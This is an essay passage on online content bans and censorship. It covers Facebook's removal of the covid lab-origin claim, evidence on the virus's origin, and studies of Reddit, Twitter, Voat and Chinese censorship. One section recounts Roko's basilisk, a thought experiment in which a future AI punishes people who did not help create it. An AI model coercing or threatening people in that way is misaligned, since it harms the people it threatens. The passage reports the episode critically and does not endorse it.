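Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed claims it thought could soon hurt someone, such as that drinking bleach cures the virus. On 8 February 2021, in an update to Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, it announced that it would also remove several "debunked" claims, including that covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines cause autism, and that it is safer to catch a disease than to be vaccinated against it. Groups and accounts that kept sharing these claims might be removed too.

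"Debunked" was a fair description of the claim about autism, which researchers had tested for years in large numbers of children, but not of the claim about the virus. The only international mission sent to China specifically to study the virus's origin was still under way or had only just finished, and it did not publish its report until March.

The claim that the virus came from a laboratory was also less likely to injure anyone directly. Someone who believes that bleach is a cure may drink it, but the effects of believing in a laboratory origin are harder to predict. One serious worry was hostility towards Asian people. Asian Americans Advancing Justice later complained that people were scapegoating Asian Americans for the virus's arrival in the United States. The risk of such hostility may be a good reason to discuss the origin carefully, but it is not a good reason to call a claim debunked.

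Facebook's rules still let users write that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. By the time outsiders reviewed the rules, users could also ask questions and speculate. But a cautious person who had heard that Facebook was deleting posts about the Wuhan laboratory might well have avoided the subject altogether. Huemer calls this penumbral suppression. Facebook published no figures for individual claims, so outsiders can't tell how many posts about the origin it deleted, let alone how many people decided not to write one.

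### Why Facebook changed its mind

On 26 May 2021, after removing the claim for 107 days, Facebook said it would stop, citing "ongoing investigations" and consultations with public health experts. The Washington Times (2021) noted that Facebook did not say which investigations. The Express Tribune reported that the change came as President Joe Biden announced that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories, possibly including a laboratory accident.

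Scientific opinion had also begun to shift in public. On 14 May *Science* published a letter from 18 scientists who wanted a proper investigation of both hypotheses. They included Jesse Bloom and Michael Worobey, who study how viruses evolve, and the molecular biologist Alina Chan. The letter and Biden's announcement came within two weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to Facebook's decision, but the timing suggests that Biden's order at least determined when Facebook acted.

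Someone who expects errors to be corrected can say that this one was brief. Facebook lifted its ban after 15 weeks, compared with 16 years for the Soviet ban on genetics, and nobody at Facebook had to lose power first. During those weeks, people could still argue about the origin in newspapers, in journals and on other websites.

Someone who expects suppression to entrench errors can reply that the ban was short because Facebook's moderators had no power over *Science* or the president. If they had, the company might have kept citing an expert consensus that nobody was allowed to dispute.

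Facebook's later actions give this reply some support. In July 2022 its parent company, by then called Meta, asked its Oversight Board whether to keep removing covid misinformation. The Board is a group of outsiders that Meta set up to review its content decisions. In *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, the Board found that Meta had dropped or amended at least two of the claims on its removal list, one about the origin and one about the death rate. But Meta had not gone back to the health authorities to ask whether the claims it was still removing were false. The Board told Meta to review every claim regularly, consult dissenting experts and publish the results. It also wanted Meta to disclose requests from governments, some of which might want to control discussion of the pandemic's origins. A company with such a process might have noticed for itself in March 2021 that the origin was not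 settled.

### The other claims on the list

A rule that wrongly removes one claim may still do more good than harm if its other targets are false. By 2022 Meta was removing about 80 claims, many of them absurd, such as that 5G phone networks transmit covid-19, that vaccines make people magnetic, that face masks contain harmful worms, and that nobody had died of the disease. These claims are much easier for a moderator to judge than the origin of a virus.

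Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts and comments from Facebook and Instagram as covid misinformation. It restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, or just under 5 per cent. That share doesn't show how often Meta was wrong, because it reviewed appeals only when it had capacity, and some people presumably didn't appeal. Meta also assessed only whether a post broke its rules, not whether the rules were right, and a moderator who removed a post in March 2021 for saying that the virus was man-made was applying the rules correctly.

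Even an accurate error rate would not be enough to calculate selectivity, which also depends on what the moderators left up. Suppose people posted 100 million false claims about covid, and Meta removed 25.7 million of them along with 1.3 million accurate posts that contradicted them. The table shows how selectivity changes with the total number of such accurate posts. Both totals are invented.

| Accurate posts written | Share of false posts removed | Share of accurate posts removed |
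|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 26% | 3% |
| 5 million | 26% | 26% |

In the first row, the moderators are highly selective. In the second, they silence errors and corrections at the same rate, so the tipping point does not move, even though 95 per cent of what they remove is false. The Board said Meta needed to publish data showing whether it was removing too many legitimate posts.

Some true claims also closely resembled false ones. When Meta asked one health authority whether covid vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority said there was no evidence that they do, but it mentioned reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after vaccination, especially in boys and young men. It added that an unfounded fear of heart attacks could lead people to refuse vaccines. Anyone enforcing a ban on the heart attack claim would have to leave the myocarditis claim alone, and Meta relied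 heavily on software to find posts that broke its rules.

In March 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers, or about 10,000 posts per article. A single wrong article could therefore put a mistaken warning on thousands of posts. People could still read those posts and decide for themselves, which they could not do once Facebook had removed a post.

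The Board let Meta keep its policy while the global emergency lasted. Many of the people it consulted thought it best to err on the side of saving lives. That is a good argument for removing fake cures, since leaving one up may kill someone and removing a post by mistake does little harm. It is a much weaker argument for banning a claim about where the virus came from.

### What China withheld

Facebook's rule destroyed no evidence, and most of the evidence investigators want was gone or out of their reach more than a year before the rule existed. The Wuhan institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline in autumn 2019. Officials shut the Huanan seafood market on 31 December, removed its animals without testing them and disinfected the site. On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy their early samples of the virus. At least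 100 people who fell ill in December 2019 gave samples, but only about 20 genetic sequences have reached researchers abroad.

Events after May 2021 help to separate the two kinds of suppression. A laboratory origin became a respectable subject once Facebook had lifted its ban and Biden had ordered an inquiry, but China did not become more forthcoming. That summer the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a second investigation, including audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and a Chinese health minister called the plan "impossible". WHO (2025) says that China has still not shared hundreds of early sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in its laboratories.

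An Associated Press investigation, which Anderson cites, found that Beijing had obstructed efforts to trace the virus from the first weeks of the outbreak. Western scientists might have got more information from China if they had pressed harder in early 2020 instead of dismissing the laboratory hypothesis, but this obstruction makes that less likely. US agencies also withheld the data behind their intelligence reports when WHO asked for it.

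### Where the question stands

The evidence for an animal origin is substantial. A 2022 study in *Science* found that the homes of the earliest known patients clustered around the Huanan market, about 10 kilometres from the institute. A 2024 study in *Cell* found traces of the virus in the corner of the market where traders sold live mammals, along with genetic material from raccoon dogs and other species that could have carried it. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Worobey, who worked on these studies, told NPR that the chance of such a pattern arising by coincidence was "1 in 10,000".

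That figure is only as reliable as the list of early patients. Wuhan's early rule for counting cases would have produced some clustering around the market wherever the outbreak began. Worobey's team could answer that patients with no known link to the market also clustered around it. Even so, the virus might have first infected someone elsewhere and then spread quickly at the market. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

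The case for a laboratory origin rests mostly on circumstantial evidence. Chan points to a 2018 grant proposal in which the Wuhan institute and American partners described inserting a furin cleavage site into a SARS-like virus. The US defence research agency refused to fund it. No one has shown that the institute had a close ancestor of the covid virus, and the nearest known relative came from bats in Laos.

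The most thorough official review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of 27 scientists. They judged an animal origin the best supported hypothesis. They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, but said they could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident without data from the laboratories. The experts did not all agree. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, another member resigned, and one remaining member objected to considering that possibility of an accident at all.

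American intelligence agencies have been divided over the origin of covid-19 since their first joint review in 2021. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, the CIA had been undecided for years when its director asked for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The table summarises the main positions.

| Who | Preferred explanation | Confidence |
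|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisory group, 2025 | Animals | Inconclusive |
| Most virologists who study pandemic origins | Animals | High |
| Four US intelligence bodies, 2021 | Animals | Low |
| CIA, 2025 | Research-related | Low |
| FBI | Research-related | Moderate |
| White House, 2025 | Laboratory leak | Treats it as settled |
| Chinese government, 2025 | Frozen goods from abroad | Says its own inquiry is finished |

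Facebook banned and later allowed the claim that people made the virus. That claim has less support than either an animal origin or an accident with a natural virus. Facebook was still wrong to call it debunked in February 2021, and later research shows why openness was useful. Worobey signed the letter asking for the laboratory hypothesis to be taken seriously, then helped produce the best evidence against it. People who suspected a laboratory origin had more reason to listen to him than to someone who had dismissed the idea from the start.

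### A new official answer

The US government has since become certain of the opposite. In 2025 it replaced some covid-19 information websites with a page called *Lab Leak*, which presents a laboratory origin as the truth. In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Even the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which has spent years trying to obtain such records, wrote in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the press release went further than the documents appeared to. At a Senate hearing on 29 July, Fauci declined more than 100 times to answer questions, for fear of prosecution. The committee later voted along party lines to hold him in contempt.

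Each side says the other has damaged trust in science. The virologist Felicia Goodrum thinks that Paul's campaign is meant to "sow distrust in science and scientists" and that the dispute is already hindering research to prevent the next pandemic. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*, partly blame journalists for giving the two hypotheses false balance. All four authors also wrote "Proximal Origin", so critics can answer that they helped cause the distrust by sounding too certain in 2020. Both explanations are plausible, but neither side has measured how much trust was lost or separated the effect of the early statements from that of lockdowns, vaccine mandates and party politics.

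The US government, which accuses others of hiding the truth about the origin of covid-19, has not released all of its own intelligence on the question. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says it can't publish more of its reports. According to *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), a retired CIA officer disputed this in November 2026, saying the reports were still readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts.

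## What bans and censorship do to audiences

Nobody knows how Facebook's ban on posts calling the covid virus man-made affected the people who would otherwise have read them. Researchers have studied other bans more closely. They have counted how many people a message still reaches after a ban, tracked users after a platform removed them, and looked for signs that a ban made others curious. In one case, they estimated what censorship kept a country's scholars from writing over several generations. They have much less often checked whether bans made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

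### Closing forums on Reddit

In summer 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several forums under a new rule against harassment. One of them, FatPeopleHate, had over 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule pictures of overweight people. Another had over 20,000 and hosted violent racist abuse of Black Americans.

In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues compared everyone who had posted at least five times in either of the two closed Reddit forums with similar people from other forums that those members used. They matched people by how old their accounts were, how much they posted and how other users had scored their comments. To measure hate speech, they used software to find words far more common in the closed forums than on the rest of Reddit, then kept only those that people mostly used hatefully.

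| | FatPeopleHate | The racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit | 21% | 19% |
| Matched users who stopped posting on Reddit | 10% | 16% |
| Fall in members' excess use of hateful words | 91% | 81% |
| The same, with the software's unfiltered list | 82% | 59% |

Excess use is how much more often members used the words than the matched users did. Members of FatPeopleHate at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other forums, but hate speech did not rise significantly there. Some members set up replacement forums such as "fatpeoplehate2", but within weeks Reddit closed them or people stopped using them.

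Part of the fall was automatic, because members had used many of these words in the forums that Reddit closed. The total would have dropped even if nobody had behaved differently elsewhere. Suppose a member writes 100 slurs a month in a forum and 20 elsewhere. If Reddit closes the forum and he then writes 16 elsewhere, his total falls by 87 per cent, but the number he writes elsewhere falls by only 20 per cent.

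Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this problem by leaving the banned forums out of their count. They studied Reddit's ban of 29 June 2020, which forbade hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. They identified 112 of the larger forums and some 189,000 people who had commented there earlier that year. After the ban, these people used 20 per cent fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit, even compared with others in the same discussions. The heaviest users of the closed forums stayed on Reddit and wrote about 10 per cent more comments in other forums.

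This is better evidence that people changed their behavior, but the reason is still uncertain. Slurs fell about as much among people who had hardly used the closed forums as among people who had spent most of their time there. If losing the forum caused the change, one might expect the regulars to change more. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that having used such a forum at all matters more than how often. But the new rule applied everywhere on Reddit, and people who habitually used slurs had the most reason to be careful, whether or not their forum had closed.

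FatPeopleHate's own rules forbade any "fat sympathy", so nobody there was allowed to argue against its members' views. After Reddit closed the forum, many members spent more time in places where people could disagree with them. Banning a forum can therefore bring people into contact with criticism as well as cut them off from it. Neither study measured whether the members met more disagreement or paid any attention to it.

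Both studies also measured abuse rather than error. They support Yudkowsky's claim that moderators can improve a forum by removing its worst contributors, and Huemer's view that forums should usually delete insults. Neither study shows whether a ban stops people from believing something false.

### Twitter after the Capitol riot

Twitter's mass ban of accounts in January 2021 is more relevant to false beliefs. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users to compare people who had followed the removed accounts with people who hadn't, before 6 January and after 12 January.

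Removing the accounts from Twitter necessarily reduced the misinformation they spread. Misinformation also fell among their followers, who had fewer such posts to pass on. Many other people who had been spreading misinformation left the platform voluntarily.

McCabe and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this the removals caused, because the riot happened at the same time. Some people may have stopped repeating claims about a stolen election because the violence shocked them or because the election was finally over. However, the users who remained typically shared other news, both liberal and conservative, as much as before, so they had not simply gone quiet about politics.

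That result is also some evidence that the bans reduced misinformation selectively, since the followers shared less of it but no less ordinary news. But Twitter had removed whole accounts, so anything accurate that those 70,000 users might have posted disappeared too, and nobody has compared that loss with the reduction in misinformation.

### Where banned communities go

Chandrasekharan and colleagues accepted that Reddit's ban might have moved hateful behaviour to other websites. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) cites research which found that after the removals of January 2021, toxicity fell on mainstream platforms and rose on alternative ones as the removed users regrouped.

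*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) is the best study of how bans affect audiences. It followed two Reddit communities whose leaders moved them to their own websites. The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. Incels was for men who blamed their looks for their failure to find partners, and Reddit banned it in November 2017. The researchers collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

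Both communities shrank. On The_Donald's new site, daily posts fell by 55 per cent, active users by 65 per cent and newcomers by 30 per cent from their earlier averages. Incels lost 73 per cent of its posts. The remaining members posted more often than the old average, but mainly because the keenest members were the ones who moved. Among The_Donald's members, 8,651 used the same name on both sites. They had averaged 127 posts each in four months on Reddit, compared with 37 for members in general. After the move, a typical one of them posted about 43 per cent less.

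The most active quarter of users cut their posting to about a fourth of its earlier level. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the ban did not inflame a dedicated core. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because people who have been unusually active for four months tend to slow down. The least active quarter roughly doubled their posting, as one would expect, since people who have been unusually quiet tend to pick up again.

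Members of The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats and communists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 per cent. The loss of moderate members does not fully explain this rise, because the share of toxic posts also rose by about 32 per cent among the people with matching names. That figure leaves out anyone who wrote no toxic posts before the move or none after it. Incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

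This partly supports Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling, in which the less committed members leave and the rest become more extreme. Some individuals changed as well as the average, which his account doesn't require. But users of the new site no longer had to worry about Reddit's administrators, so they may have been writing what they had previously held back. Software that rates posts can't distinguish a person who has become more hateful from one who has stopped hiding their hatred.

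Whether the result was good depends on what one counts. If toxicity rose by 42 per cent across all of The_Donald's posts while the number of posts fell by 55 per cent, the total number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 36 per cent. The rise in toxicity also began to fade by about 0.006 percentage points a day, and at that rate would have disappeared after five months. However, the researchers stopped measuring after four months, and they found no significant fading among the people with matching names. They call the relationship between such figures and real-world harm "still fuzzy".

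They suggest that platforms should ban toxic communities early, before they have enough members to start again elsewhere. This follows from their figures, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's advice to be slow to expel dissenters. A platform that acts early has less evidence about whether a community is dangerous or merely unpopular.

Many banned communities moved to Voat, a copy of Reddit that advertised itself as a home for free speech and closed in December 2020. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the corresponding Voat forums for 90 days before and after each ban. The count for FatPeopleHate rose from 180 to 46,750. This was only about 7 per cent of the former activity on Reddit, where the forum had 1.2 million posts in a little over five months of 2015, or about 680,000 every 90 days.

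Ahmed also estimated how much of the talk was about bans and censorship, using a sample of 609 posts and comments that one person had read and classified. In FatPeopleHate, the share fell from 11 to 1.5 per cent, but the forum had grown so much that the number of such comments still rose from about 20 to about 700. These comments suggest that the ban made people angry, but that they mostly went back to what they had done before. Ahmed did not match individuals across the two sites, so some of the comments may have come from people who had never used the original forum.

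Reddit banned GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018. Earlier research that Ahmed cites found that its members were more likely than FatPeopleHate's to rebuild their old connections on Voat. They may have been more committed, but moving was also easier for them because Voat was larger by then and already had several QAnon forums. A ban seems to work less well against people who share an elaborate belief and have another platform to move to.

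The arrivals also affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of Voat's ordinary forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures, through four waves of Reddit bans, and found that toxicity doubled. Fewer than 5 per cent of the newcomers reached central positions in most months, but they outnumbered the older members and talked mainly to one another. Meanwhile, the number of established users fell from about 800 to about 200. The two groups mixed more after 2018, but by then the hostile style had become normal.

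Tomašević and colleagues counted anyone who joined after a ban as a newcomer, and a site that promised few rules would have attracted some hostile people even without the bans. The number of bystanders was also small. Voat's forum for funny posts only ever had about 43,000 users, while Reddit's had 250,000 in an average month. Reddit's bans probably protected far more people than they harmed, but those harmed were on a site that had no say in the decision.

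### Two experiments with Chinese censorship

Bans can also attract attention to what they forbid. People often call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In China, a ban on one thing had a different effect, leading people to discover others.

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) tracked what Instagram users did next by collecting posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after the block must have been using software to get round it.

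According to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes software for getting around blocks, about 53 per cent of active Instagram users, or between 8 and 16 million people, kept using it after the block. The same software gave them access to websites that China had blocked for years, and the number of new Twitter accounts rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. Most of the new Twitter users had no obvious interest in politics. Lantern reports that about 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport, but within two days they were discussing Hong Kong as often as established users did.

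Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It can happen when people install software just to get back to their photographs, even if they aren't angry about censorship or curious about forbidden politics. The block still cut off nearly half of Instagram's users, so it worked against its immediate target. People who tag their location may differ from those who don't.

If people lacked only access to forbidden information, giving them software to bypass censorship should have a similar effect. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving a random group of university students in Beijing free use of such software for 18 months and comparing them with students who had only the censored internet. For four months, some of the students given the software also received small rewards for visiting Western news sites. The draft gives the total as 1,800 students,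 while Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives the number randomised as 1,400.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and hardly any of the others spent time on the blocked news sites. But students who received rewards spent over five times as long on foreign news as before, even after the rewards had ended, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment finished.

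They also came to know more about censored events, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted the government less. When Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these and other measures combined, the typical student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. The effect was largest for students who had few other ways of hearing uncensored news.

Two differences help reconcile the studies. Instagram's users wanted back something they had enjoyed the day before, while the students had never read the foreign newspapers and didn't know what they were missing. Twitter also showed political posts to users who had come for football, at a time when Hong Kong was in the news, whereas a student had to decide to visit a newspaper's website. Roberts told Stanford CIS that internet users are mostly impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly reduce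 its readership, whereas obvious censorship suggests that the government has something to hide.

The students in the Beijing experiment could hear the critics but mostly didn't bother. This is evidence against the assumption in the first section's model that critics get their audience back once they may speak, and it suggests that a community may not recover as soon as it lifts its restrictions. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look".

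Chen and Yang argue that censorship itself fosters this lack of interest. Their best evidence is that students came to value foreign news once they had tried it. But most people in countries without censorship don't read foreign newspapers either, and the experiment had no comparison group that had grown up with a free press. The experiment shows that students underestimated the value of foreign news, but not how much censorship contributed to this.

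The students also passed on little of what they learned. If a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If each informed student told three friends at this rate, she would inform about 0.4 friends on average, and the chain would end with an average of fewer than two informed people, including her. This is the opposite of the chain reaction Yudkowsky feared. A correction, like a weak rumour, can die out because each person who learns of it informs fewer than one other on average. The researchers could measure only roommates, so they may have missed other conversations. They also calculated that if every student received the rewards as well as access, enough of them would start reading to inform the entire student population.

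### A thought experiment that LessWrong banned

Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, drew attention to an idea in 2010 by trying to suppress it. A member called Roko had suggested that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who knew that it could exist but had not helped to create it. If so, reading the argument could put someone in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills people who look at it, and journalists have been retelling the story ever since.

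Some members had reportedly found the argument very distressing. Defenders of the ban also say it was safe, because nobody lost anything by not reading the argument if it was wrong, and reading it was dangerous if it was right.

The case for LessWrong's ban leaves out the people who had already read the argument. If the argument was wrong, they needed to hear why, and the ban removed the refutations along with the idea. For instance, someone who recognises the argument as a kind of blackmail might conclude that the best defence is to ignore such threats, but she could not explain this on the site where the frightened readers were. Meanwhile, people who thought the idea was silly wondered why anybody had banned it. Outsiders could easily infer that LessWrong's members believed it, and the members could not correct them there.

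Banning discussion of Roko's basilisk was very likely to draw attention to it (the Streisand effect), because a story about a forbidden idea is more exciting than the idea itself. The case is poor evidence about bans in general, since we hear about only the few that become famous.

### Scholars who never start

The studies of Reddit and Twitter covered a few weeks or months and mostly followed people who were already active when the ban began, so they would miss anyone the ban discouraged from starting. Blasutto and de la Croix's estimates for Italy suggest that such people matter a great deal. Both printers and scholars moved into work that the Church permitted, so a writer with an unorthodox manuscript found fewer printers willing to publish it, even before a censor had read it.

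Long-run effects like these make a platform's own statistics hard to interpret. The Church came to censor a smaller share of scholars, perhaps partly because fewer people were trying to write anything it would ban, so the decline alone would not show that Italy was becoming freer. Similarly, deletions on a social media site might fall because moderators have become more tolerant, because users have stopped posting falsehoods, or because people have learned to avoid the whole subject.

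The comparison with Italy is limited because a reader who leaves Reddit can find another website in minutes, whereas an Italian scholar who wanted to escape the Church's lists might have had to emigrate.

### What people who live with censorship think

For *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025) surveyed 384 people and interviewed 30 about how censorship and false information affect each other. Participants were in or from several countries, including Bangladesh, China, Cuba, Iran, Venezuela and the United States. Over 79 per cent of those surveyed agreed that censorship makes it harder to check information. People who said censorship had affected them more also said they came across false information more often.

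Interviewees described a cycle in which censorship removes the reports that would expose a falsehood, this helps propagandists spread it, and governments then use the false information to justify more censorship. This is very close to the prediction that suppression makes errors self-perpetuating.

The study records perceptions, though, so it can't show that the cycle exists. The researchers chose people who had experienced both censorship and false information. Someone who follows politics closely will probably notice more of both, which could produce the link even if neither caused the other. Hakami and colleagues also argue that the most effective censorship creates "information cocoons", in which people can't see that anyone is manipulating them. If that is right, the people most affected would not know to mention it in a survey.

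### Exposure and belief

Most of these studies counted posts, slurs, accounts or visits, and people can see less of a claim without believing it any less. McCabe and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which reshared posts on social media exposed people to more political news but did not detectably change their beliefs or opinions.

The number of people who see a claim is also a poor guide to how many believe it if a ban moves the claim to a place with no critics. Suppose 2,000 people see a false claim on a large site and a tenth of them believe it. A correction under the post, like those X sometimes displays, then changes the minds of half the believers, leaving 100. The table shows what would happen if the site banned the claim and some of its audience followed it to a smaller site where nobody corrected it. The shares of the audience that move come from the cases above, and the other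 numbers are invented.

| | People who see the claim | People who end up believing it |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, with a correction | 2,000 | 100 |
| 7% follow it, as with FatPeopleHate's posts on Voat | 140 | 14 |
| 35% follow it, as with The_Donald's active users | 700 | 70 |
| 53% follow it, as with Instagram's users in China | 1,060 | 106 |

In this example, a ban reduces false belief unless more than half of the audience follows the claim to the smaller site. Most of the evidence from Reddit puts the share who move below half, and casual readers are probably less likely to move than people who post. But false belief falls less than exposure does. With The_Donald's figure, 65 per cent fewer people see the claim but only 30 per cent fewer believe it. If corrections on the large site worked better than assumed here, or people on the small site were easier to persuade, a ban could increase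 false belief even if a smaller share of the audience moved.

The calculation also assumes that the claim is false. If it is true, a fall in exposure is a loss, but researchers who measure reach would count it as a success. McCabe and colleagues could call their result a reduction in misinformation only because they relied on somebody's judgement of what was misinformation. The same methods could have shown that Facebook's ban was working well in spring 2021, but they would not have shown that the company was wrong to call the question settled.

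Chen and Yang came closest to measuring accuracy, because they asked students factual questions about events the censors had hidden. Their other measures are harder to judge, because a student who becomes more pessimistic about the economy or more suspicious of the government is not necessarily better informed.

A platform could extend their approach to its own rules by introducing a ban in some randomly chosen places before others, then surveying readers in both, including people who had left for other sites. The survey would need to cover both the false claims the ban targets and the true ones that resemble them. For example, a platform that banned posts saying covid vaccines cause heart attacks could ask whether people believed that claim and whether they knew about the rare cases of myocarditis in young men. If fewer people believed the false claim where the ban came first, but fewer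 also knew about the myocarditis cases, the platform would have found a harm from its rule that a count of deleted posts leaves out.
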